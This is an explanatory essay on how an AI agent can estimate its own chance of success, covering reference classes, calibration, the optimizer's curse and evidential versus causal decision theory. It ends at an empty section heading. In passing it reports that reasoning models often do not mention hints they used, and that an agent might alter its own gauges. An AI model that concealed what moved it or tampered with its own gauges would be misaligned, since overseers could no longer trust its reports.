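# Reference Class Errors in an AI's Forecasts of Its Own Plans

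## What an agent estimates when it forecasts its own plan

An AI agent is a program, now usually one that runs on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, such as editing files, running tests, sending messages or placing orders. Before it starts or while it works, an agent can state a probability that its own plan or task will succeed, called its self-estimate. To form one, it can use the success rate of a set of earlier cases, its reference class, as a guide. A reference class error occurs when the earlier cases differ from the new one in a way that affects the outcome, which can make the estimate wrong even if the agent calculates it correctly from those cases.

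A hypothetical purchasing agent decides each day whether to bid for a contract. Its only rival is weak on half the days and strong on the other half. The agent cannot observe the rival's strength directly, but it has a reading, perhaps from published prices, that is right 80% of the time. A bid wins 80% of the time against a weak rival and 20% of the time against a strong one. So far the agent has bid only when the reading was "weak".

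The rival is weak on 100 of 200 days, and the reading is "weak" on 80 of those 100. The reading is also "weak" on 20 of the 100 days when the rival is strong. The agent therefore bids 100 times. It wins 64 of its 80 bids against a weak rival and 4 of its 20 bids against a strong one, so it wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of its bids.

68% is the right estimate for the next bid if that bid comes about the same way the others did, on a "weak" reading and against a rival that behaves as before. Otherwise the agent can make several kinds of error.

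The agent may use the wrong set of past cases. Suppose this morning's reading is "strong" and the agent considers bidding anyway, because its owner badly wants the contract. None of the 100 bids in the record were made on a day with a "strong" reading, so the agent has no data about bidding in this situation.

An agent may also draw the wrong inference from its own choice. In the record, the rival was weak four out of five times the agent bid, because a "weak" reading prompted each bid. An agent that notices this pattern could infer from its plan to bid that the rival is probably weak. That inference is sound if a "weak" reading prompted this bid too. But if the owner has ordered a bid every day, the agent will bid whatever the reading, so its bid is no longer evidence about the rival. An agent that cannot tell which cue moved it to bid may make the opposite mistake and ignore what its own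 inclination reveals about the situation.

The rival may also respond to the agent. The record of old bids comes from a period when the rival took no notice of the agent. A company that keeps losing contracts has a reason to find out why, and if its managers work out that the agent bids when they look weak, they can cut their prices on those days. Studying the old bids more carefully will not help the agent predict this, because they all predate the change.

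### Past cases and the case at hand

The base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. For the class "all my bids so far", it is 68 wins in 100 bids, or 68%. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) calls this kind of information distributional and contrasts it with singular information, which is evidence about the particular case. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional.

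An inside-view estimate is based on the details of the plan, while an outside-view estimate is based on the record of similar cases. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he first noticed the difference. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years, yet his own estimate, minutes earlier, had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke, and the story doesn't prove that the method works, but it does show how much the two views can differ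 even when they come from the same well-informed person.

Most cases belong to more than one reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's novel could go with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. The broadest class gives the most reliable statistics, but its members may have little in common with the new book. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new book may be unlike anything the author has sold before. The bidding agent has the same difficulty. Its next bid belongs to the class of all its bids, which has a base rate of 68%. It also belongs either to the class of bids against a weak rival (80%) or to the class of bids against a strong one (20%). The narrower class would give a better estimate, but the agent does not know which one the bid belongs to.

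### Observing an act and setting it

The 68% is a conditional probability, P(O|A), which is how often outcome O occurs among cases where act A was taken. An agent choosing what to do may instead want the interventional probability, P(O|do(A)), which is how often O would occur if A were taken regardless of the usual reasons for taking it.

A barometer illustrates the difference. Suppose rain falls on 30% of all days and on 75% of days when the barometer is low, so P(rain|low) is 75%. If someone pushes the needle down by hand every morning, rain still falls on 30% of days, so P(rain|do(low)) is 30%. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) also uses a barometer to explain the notation, but mistakenly puts the probability of rain after the intervention at zero. The effect of moving the needle is zero, which means the probability of rain does not change.

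*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, defines confounding as this disagreement between the two probabilities. A confounder is a factor that influences both whether an act is taken and whether it succeeds. For the bidding agent, the confounder is the rival's strength, which affects who wins and also affects the reading that the agent uses to decide whether to bid. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two open paths between act and outcome, one direct and one that runs back from the act to the hidden factor and then to the outcome. A conditional probability includes the association along both paths. The do-operation cuts the link from the hidden factor to the act, leaving only the direct path.

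The conditional probability may still be the right one to use. If the agent keeps to its rule and bids on "weak" readings, it will still win 68% of its bids. The two quantities measure different things, and decision theorists have long disagreed about which one an agent should use when it deliberates.

### Scoring a self-estimate

To judge an agent's self-estimate, one must first define what it estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the probability that the whole task ends in success, given everything that has happened so far. Whether the current step is correct is a poor substitute, because a long task usually has many valid routes and several different next moves may be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar target for coding agents, the probability that an agent running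 on a given model will complete a task, given the available information. That information may be only the task description or may include a finished piece of code. Both definitions specify the event to forecast, but not which past cases the agent should consult.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the bidding agent states a 68% chance of winning before each of its 100 bids and wins 68, it is perfectly calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex were overconfident when they reviewed proposed solutions to 100 programming tasks. The agents put the chance of success at 73% on average, but 35% of the solutions worked.

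Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that states 68% every time scores 0.5, since all its forecasts tie. An agent can score 1 and still be badly calibrated, for example if it states 90% before every success and 80% before every failure.

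The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The agent that always states 68% scores about 0.218, because each of the 68 wins contributes 0.32² to the average and each of the 32 losses contributes 0.68². The table compares this method with two other ways of forecasting the same 100 bids.

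| Forecast before each bid | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% every time | Exact | 0.50 | 0.218 |
| 90% every time | 22 points too high | 0.50 | 0.266 |
| 80% if the rival is weak, 20% if strong | Exact | 0.72 | 0.160 |

The forecaster in the bottom row would need to know the rival's strength for certain. It is no better calibrated than the agent that always states 68%, but its forecasts are more useful, and its Brier score is better.

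The Brier score comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. He tried it on ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. His formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The modern score is half of his, or about 0.095 for these forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to state 30% each time, which scores 0.21 on the modern scale. Brier also compared a longer series of 85 forecasts with how often it rained. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time, and when they gave it less than 20%, it rained about 7% of the time. They could tell wet periods from dry ones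 fairly well, but their high probabilities were much too high.

All these measures describe performance on the cases used to calculate them. The bidding agent that always states 68% is exactly calibrated over its 100 bids, but that is no evidence about days with a "strong" reading, because it has never bid on one.

### Forecasting the weather and forecasting a plan

Brier's forecasters could not change the rain by forecasting it. According to Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, most work on scoring forecasts takes for granted that the forecaster cannot influence the event, and McCarthy stated this as one of his assumptions in 1956.

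Forecasts about people often break the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect its outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would cause economic activity and so disturb the outcome it described. He thought this problem set social events apart from natural ones. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument and adds present-day examples. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers go there and the road fills up. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that even weather forecasts meet the assumption only over short horizons, because climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather.

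An agent forecasting its own plan is even less like the meteorologist, because it uses the forecast to decide whether the event will happen at all. Suppose the purchasing agent bids only when it puts its chance of winning above 50%. If it estimates 40%, it doesn't bid, so it gets no result to check the estimate against. When its estimates are too high, it bids and sees some of those bids fail, but estimates that are too low can go uncorrected for as long as it acts on them. Boeken and colleagues make the same distinction between the correctness of forecasts for actions someone may actually take and the correctness of forecasts for actions no one will take.

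Views differ on how an agent should form its estimate. Advocates of the outside view would have it start from the success rate of similar past cases and move away from that figure only for good reason. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should value an act by the outcomes to be expected on learning that it takes the act, which gives a bid made on a "strong" reading a 32% chance. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should value an act only by what the act would bring about, which gives 50% for a bid made regardless of the reading. Economists and computer scientists who study forecasts that alter their own targets look for a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people or agents have reacted to it. Those who start from game theory treat the rival as an adaptive opponent, one that changes its behaviour in response to what the agent does or is expected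 to do. They would predict the rival's response first, and under one assumption about that response the estimate is 38%.

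## The case for starting from past cases

Advocates of the outside view see some use in the details of a plan, but they argue that people who reason from those details tend to err in the same direction, and that the record of similar cases can correct the error. Kahneman and Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy. Planners underestimate how long a project will take or how much it will cost, even when they have missed many earlier deadlines of their own. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error often persists when planners are penalized for it.

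Part of the cause is that small risks add up. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. An AI agent with a long plan has the same problem. If it completes each of 20 steps 97% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task only about 54% of the time, even though checking each step would reveal nothing wrong. Adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their original figure. Someone who takes the outside view starts from how long such projects usually take, which already includes delays from mishaps that nobody thought to list.

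People are also too sure of their estimates. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, when people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside them more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature did much better, probably because they repeatedly faced similar situations and soon learned the outcomes. An agent that tries a new kind of plan hasn't had that repeated feedback.

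Kahneman and Tversky proposed keeping the inside view but moving it towards the average of the reference class, by an amount that depends on how predictable the outcome is. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The editor believes that 80% of the time he could tell which of two manuscripts will sell better. Guessing would give 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and keep 60% of the distance from the average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions had no bearing on sales, the forecast for every book of this type would be 4,000. When they proposed this method in 1977, they acknowledged that nobody had tested it systematically.

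### Reference class forecasting

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the idea became a procedure for public works. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that getting valid data on good comparison projects is the hardest and slowest part of the procedure.

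Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed road projects to work out how much the UK Department for Transport should add to its cost estimates. 80% of the projects had overrun their budgets by 32% or less, so a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget adds 32%. A motorway estimated at £100 million then gets a budget of £132 million. A planner who will accept even odds adds 15%. For rail, the figures are 57% and 40%. Planners may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects.

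Good evidence shows that planners' forecasts need correcting. In the data that Flyvbjerg reports, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more and roads 20% more, and forecasts did not improve over 70 years. Flyvbjerg blames optimism, along with planners who skew their forecasts to win funding. If the cause were poor data or crude models, the errors should average out near zero and shrink as methods improve.

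There is less evidence that the method produces better forecasts. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20% lower, which was more realistic but still too high. In construction, adding the average past overrun to forecasts will remove the average error if future projects resemble past ones, but it is uncertain whether they will. Flyvbjerg helped design the method, and his paper does not compare forecasts made with and without it on finished projects.

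The first recorded use, in October 2004, was a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected it to cost about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the 57% addition for rail to the base cost of £255 million and estimated that £400 million would be enough with 80% probability. Arup warned that even this was probably too low because of a reference class error. The 57% came from budgets at the time of the decision to build, and the tram was still at an earlier stage, when more could go wrong. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices, though one project cannot show whether an 80% forecast was sound.

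### Picking the plan that looks best

An agent without human optimism could still overrate its plans. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever someone compares several uncertain estimates and picks the highest.

Suppose an agent considers five plans, each with a true 40% chance of success, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be too high unless all five fall below 40%, which happens one time in 32. On average, it will be 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, or about 52%, but the chosen plan will still succeed only 40% of the time. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one favours optimistic errors.

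The overestimate grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes figures that put the average at 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about two for 30. If the errors in an agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and it picks the most promising of 30 equally good plans, it would overrate that plan by about 20 points on average.

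If the plans differ in quality, the overestimate shrinks, because the plan that looks best is more often the best one. Smith and Winkler explained in a 2007 correction that it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. For example, an agent might choose among three plans with true chances of 30%, 40% and 50%, with the same 10-point errors in its estimates. According to the corrected figures, it picks the best plan 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 5.4 points on average, rather than the 2.2 points originally reported.

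Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is what the agent would have expected before it analysed the plan. Suppose the true chances of an agent's plans average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in its estimates have the same standard deviation. The estimate and the prior then get equal weight, so an estimate of 52% becomes 46%. The adjustment can also change which plan the agent should prefer. An estimate of 60% with 20-point errors falls to 44%, while an estimate of 55% with 5-point errors falls only to 52%.

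This correction is much the same as the editor's, and it gives an agent a reason to consult past cases no matter how carefully the agent analyses each plan. But one reader of Muehlhauser's essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The average of past plans is a natural choice, but the agent must still decide which past plans to average.

### One plan, many classes

A case belongs to many classes, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866. For example, an agent might be about to move a company's customer data to a new database. The table shows some invented records that its developer might hold.

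| Reference class | Past cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, all tasks | 50,000 | 62% |
| This model, all tasks | 4,000 | 71% |
| This model with these tools, all tasks | 300 | 78% |
| All agents, database moves | 500 | 35% |
| This model with these tools, database moves | 4 | 75% |

The planned move belongs to all five classes in the table, and every figure could be correct. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, proves that narrower is better when the forecaster knows the exact rate in each class. The proof holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any measure, such as the Brier score, that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. Forecasters who give the same number to cases they cannot tell apart can do no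 better than to state the rate in the narrowest class they can identify. The purchasing agent's bids fit this result, since separate forecasts for weak and strong rivals had a better Brier score than a forecast of 68% for every bid.

Forecasters seldom know the exact rate in a narrow class. If three of four database moves succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Wallmann's *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* addresses the choice between a relevant class with a vague rate and a less relevant class with a precise one. Thorn suggests estimating the narrow class's rate from that of a broader class that contains it, and shows that this is often possible.

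For the database move, though, the agent would have to choose between two broader classes. This model with these tools succeeds 78% of the time, while agents in general succeed at database moves 35% of the time, and neither class contains the other. Suppose the agent gives the broader rate as much weight as ten past cases and then adds its own four. Its estimate is 77% if it starts from 78%, but 46% if it starts from 35%. The result still depends mostly on which class it chose, even though the four cases resemble the plan most closely. The usual view, which goes back to Reichenbach, is that no conclusion can be drawn from two such conflicting rates without good data on the cases that belong to both classes. Thorn disputes this view in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*.

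Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. He found versions of it in the other leading interpretations of probability, and thought that those which escape it do so by giving too little guidance on what to believe. If he is right, an agent can't avoid the problem by treating its 77% or 46% as a degree of belief. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so a plan has a chance of success only relative to some description of it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, likewise argues against the proposal that doctors can avoid the problem by reading probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients.

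### Settling many forecasts at once

A developer can settle more with data when it has many forecasts to judge. Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish forecasting one case from choosing a model to forecast many. Suppose the developer has two models for forecasting whether its agents will succeed at their tasks, one that relies mainly on the record of the AI model and its tools and one that relies mainly on the record of the kind of task. Both may match the actual success rate in every class anyone has checked, yet give very different forecasts for the same tasks. Roth and Tolbert prove that, with enough data, the developer can always resolve most of this disagreement, because the tasks on which the forecasts differ form a new class for testing both models.

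They developed the method with Weinstein in 2023. The developer collects the tasks on which the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen margin, splits them by which forecast is higher, and takes the larger group. Suppose this group has 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks, and its average forecasts are 78% and 35%. The developer then checks how many of the tasks in the group succeeded. No success rate can match both averages, so at least one of them must be wrong by 21.5 points or more.

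If 40% succeeded, the developer lowers the first set of forecasts by 38 points on those tasks and raises the second by 5. This improves the first forecasting model's Brier score by 0.38², or about 0.144, on the 1,000 tasks and by about 0.014 overall. The developer then looks for the next large group on which the forecasts disagree. Each round lowers at least one of the two Brier scores by some minimum amount, and a Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. By then the two sets of forecasts are close on nearly all tasks, and neither is less accurate than it was at the start.

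Roth and Tolbert give a rough estimate of how many rounds and tasks this takes. Suppose the developer wants the forecasts to agree to within 5 points on 95% of tasks, with 95% confidence, and both start with a Brier score of 0.1 or better. That takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 tasks with known outcomes. Recording more detail about each task does not raise this requirement.

None of this settles the forecast for the database move. The move will happen only once, and it could succeed or fail whether its chance was 78% or 35%. There aren't 1,000 similar moves to average over. Under the theorem, the forecasts can also still differ widely on a small share of tasks, and an unusual plan may well be one of them. Even if the forecasts agreed closely, they could still be wrong for this plan, because the tests compare forecasts with success rates in groups. The result is therefore more useful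 to a company that runs an agent on thousands of routine tasks than to an agent whose plan is unlike any before it.

### When conditions have changed

The proof also assumes that the data come from the same population as the new cases, which can stop being true of any record as it ages. The developer's 50,000 cases may involve older models, other tools or easier tasks. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that comparable cases are hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. A forecaster can also rely on an old pattern for too long, as AI forecasters sometimes do.

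Kahneman and Tversky suggest two ways to make old cases more useful. The first is to forecast a quantity that is easier to compare. The costs of two new products may have little in common, but the percentage by which each product exceeds its budget reflects how realistic its planners were. The developer of an AI agent could similarly record how far each model's self-estimates exceeded its success rate. That gap may change less from one model to the next than the success rate does. The second way is to adjust for a trend. To predict England's share of a future transport market, Kahneman and Tversky would start from its present share in a range of technologies and then allow for the long-term change in its trading position.

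The best reply to the objection is that forecasts that "this time is different" have a poor record. Planners throughout Flyvbjerg's 70 years of data could point to better models and data than their predecessors had, yet their cost forecasts were no more accurate. Kahneman and Tversky add that a fallible forecaster can predict a few exceptional outcomes correctly only by wrongly predicting many others. On this view, an agent may depart from the old rate if it has evidence of a specific change that affects the outcome, but not if it only has a general sense that the old cases are out of date.

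That standard is hard to meet soon after a change. Suppose the purchasing agent, which won 68 of its first 100 bids, wins only 9 of the next 20. It could discard the older bids, but that is another way of narrowing the class, and it leaves only 20 cases. Nine wins in 20 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The agent cannot tell from the results alone whether its rival has begun to respond or the extra losses were bad luck. It would need other evidence, such as the rival's current prices.

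## The case for treating one's own choice as evidence

An agent choosing a plan has one piece of evidence that the record of past cases leaves out, which is that it is choosing this plan now. Evidential decision theory counts that fact. According to *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the theory in 1965. He argued that an agent should value an act by its "news value", meaning how welcome it would be to learn that it was going to take the act. The formula is:

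V(A) = Σ_S P(S|A) × u(A,S)

S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S|A) is the probability of state S given that the agent takes act A, and u(A,S) is how much the agent values the result. Under EDT, an agent should take the act with the highest V.

An agent is part of the world, so its choices have causes, such as its training, its instructions and what it has just observed. Some of those causes also affect other things, so what the agent does is evidence about those things. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, holds that a choice should depend only on each act's value as a sign of good or bad outcomes, whether or not the act causes them. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) criticize EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they concede that someone who wants to know what an act would bring them has reason to consider only the worlds in which they take it. P(S|A) is the probability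 of S in those worlds.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known test of EDT is Newcomb's problem. Someone faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted they would take both.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through the case of a predictor that is right nine times out of ten:

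- V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

Under EDT the person should take one box. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the million is already in the opaque box or not, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. When one-boxers point out that they usually end up richer, two-boxers answer that the predictor gave one-boxers better options. But the two sides can agree on what the opaque box is likely to hold, since their dispute is over whether to use that forecast in choosing. As Huttegger notes, causal decision theorists accept that taking one box is evidence of the million. Someone who sees that they are about to take both boxes should expect the opaque box to be empty,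 whichever theory they hold.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Many people like EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, but few like its apparent answer to the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Since smoking is a sign of the lesion, EDT seems to imply that a person who would enjoy smoking should abstain, even though abstaining cannot remove the lesion.

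The usual reply is the tickle defence, which Jeffrey and Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, the "tickle". The table shows invented figures for 200 people, half of whom have the lesion.

| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 60 of 75 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| People without the craving | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
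| Everyone | 65 of 100 (65%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

In the general population, smokers have the lesion almost twice as often as non-smokers. But someone who notices the craving knows that their chance of having the lesion is 80%, whether or not they smoke. The craving "screens off" the act, meaning that smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits them to smoke.

Eells thought that a rational agent always has something like a tickle, namely its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle". *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out Eells's reasoning. A hidden cause can affect a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows what it believes and desires, learning whether the hidden cause is present would not help it predict its own act. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so the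 act gives the agent no evidence about the hidden cause either.

The purchasing agent has an obvious tickle, which is its reading of the rival. When the reading is "strong", the rival is weak with probability 20% and strong with probability 80%. The chance that a bid wins is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Suppose a bid costs £4,000 to prepare and a win brings in £10,000. At 32%, the bid's expected value is −£800, so under EDT the agent should not bid. At 68%, the success rate in its record, the same bid would seem to be worth £2,800.

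Critics of EDT could cite the 68% as the kind of mistake EDT leads to, since the agent would be treating its own bid as evidence that the rival is weak. Defenders answer that the agent must calculate P(S|A) using everything it knows, including the reading. The 68% record misleads an agent only if it ignores its own reading.

### Whether deliberation removes the correlation

If the tickle defence always worked, it would also change EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. An agent that fully knew its own beliefs and desires would learn nothing about the opaque box from its choice, so it would take both boxes. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this result, but they said little about how an agent comes to know its beliefs and desires while it is still deciding.

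Brian Skyrms tried to model the process with an agent that keeps a running probability that it will take both boxes, and shifts it towards whichever option currently has the higher value. An undecided agent at first leans towards one box. As it becomes surer of its choice, it learns more about itself, and the correlation between its choice and the million weakens. It stops when the two options are worth the same, at which point it is almost sure that it will take one box but has not fully decided.

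Huttegger argues that this agent stops deliberating too early, because a tie between the options is no reason to stop while the choice still carries information about what is in the box. In his model, the agent keeps learning about its own inclinations even when the options tie, so the correlation between its choice and the box's contents keeps shrinking. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but the shrinking correlation eventually leads it to take both, as causal decision theorists recommend.

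With the usual prizes, though, the agent has to know itself extremely well. Taking one box is worth more until the probabilities of finding the million under each choice are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. They start 80 points apart. If reflection narrowed the gap to one point, taking one box would still be worth $9,000 more. Huttegger accepts that some of the gap may remain if the predictor knows more about how the agent chooses than the agent can learn by reflecting. He limits his result to agents that act with what he calls integrity, meaning that only their beliefs, values and decision rule determine what they do.

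David Lewis had objected that a decision theory should also serve agents who are only partly rational and cannot quite tell how strong their own beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that the purpose is to compare the best versions of the two theories. That is a fair answer in philosophy, but it is less useful to someone building an AI agent. A developer can run the same model thousands of times and record its choices, and may well predict them better than the model can.

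The result may not extend to other problems either. Khan applied the model to Death in Damascus, in which a traveller, Tereza, can stay in Damascus or pay a small cost to flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicted she would choose. Under a simple version of EDT, she should stay to avoid the cost. Under one form of causal decision theory, she should flee with probability 47.4%. Khan found that Huttegger's model reaches that figure only if deliberation follows one very particular path. On a more natural path, Tereza becomes certain either to stay or to flee, depending on her initial probabilities.

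### When the correlation fades but the belief is wrong

Removing the correlation is not always enough. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines a cinemagoer who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. A message flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. The cinemagoer is nearly sure that they will go to the lobby only if the message has influenced them. Going would therefore be an almost certain sign that there is popcorn, so it has a higher news value than staying.

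Sobel grants Eells that deliberation would eventually make the act and the popcorn independent. By then, however, the cinemagoer is convinced that they will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Their belief about the popcorn no longer depends on the act, but it is still wrong. This difficulty doesn't show up in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, whereas the decision to go to the lobby depends on whether there is popcorn. Most real plans are like the popcorn case. The purchasing agent's bids, for example, are worth their cost only against a weak rival.

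A defender of EDT can answer that the cinemagoer has misread the evidence. Someone who goes because of a calculation about news value has not gone because of the message, and has no reason to think that going for that reason will get them popcorn. This reply works only if the cinemagoer can tell the two motives apart, and Sobel made the message subliminal so that the cinemagoer could not.

### Objections from outside Newcomb problems

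Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case with no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John knows he always makes the same choice on seeing red, and he sees red now.

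If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he does, he may have rigged the red light earlier, in which case it would not be evidence of torture, so his probability falls to between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore tells him to pay, even though all he gets for his dollar is a less informative light. Memory loss is a strange thing to assume about a person, but an AI agent that starts each session with an empty context is in much the same position, and it may be able to alter its own gauges. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their reasoning fails on one disputed view of how people should update their beliefs after losing their memory, and that EDT would probably give a different answer if it required a choice to still look best once the agent assumes it has been made.

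Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, bases his objection on an everyday example. A computer freezes about once every three weeks, so its owner puts the chance of a trouble-free week at two thirds. The owner knows nothing about repairs. It seems obvious that leaving the computer alone won't change its chance of working and that tinkering will lower it.

Vassend argues that EDT cannot accommodate both claims. Under EDT, the overall chance of a good week is an average of the chance if the owner leaves the computer alone and the chance if the owner tinkers, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose tinkering cuts the chance to 40% and the owner is 25% likely to tinker. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 66.7% + 0.25 × 40% = 60%. Leaving the computer alone now seems to raise its chance of working from 60% to 67%, even though the owner has done nothing to it. Vassend's proof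 requires only that some probability of tinkering would fit the owner's other beliefs, not that the owner actually has one. The proof has a gap, because both claims can be true if the owner is certain not to tinker, but an owner who is still deciding is not certain.

Vassend considers three replies. Evidentialists could keep two sets of probabilities, one for the computer by itself and one that includes the owner's choice, but he thinks only causal reasoning would motivate the second set. They could say that EDT ranks acts and needn't explain where the probabilities come from, but then it could match any verdict of causal decision theory and the two would no longer differ. Or they could accept that leaving the computer alone raises its chance above the overall figure. Vassend objects that the owner could then no longer set the overall figure equal to the past frequency.

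The last reply seems stronger for forecasting than Vassend allows. The figure of two thirds came from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so it is the chance of a good week for a computer left alone, rather than of a good week in general. An owner who assigns it to the right reference class compares 67% with 40% and correctly leaves the computer alone. But the objection does identify a mistake an AI agent could make, which is to treat a system's past behaviour as a fact about the system alone when it also reflects what the agent was doing at the time.

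### How well a language model knows what moved it

Both the tickle defence and Huttegger's argument depend on self-knowledge, and language models have shown only a limited amount. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted concepts into models' internal activity, and the best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected them about 20% of the time.

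An agent with partial self-knowledge can still use it to forecast. Suppose the purchasing agent notices it is about to bid, can no longer see the reading, and cannot tell whether the reading or a standing order from its owner prompted the bid. The chance of winning is 68% if the reading prompted it and 50% if the order did. An agent that thinks the two explanations equally likely should estimate a 59% chance of winning, though the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the agent judges its own motives.

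### Copies of the same model

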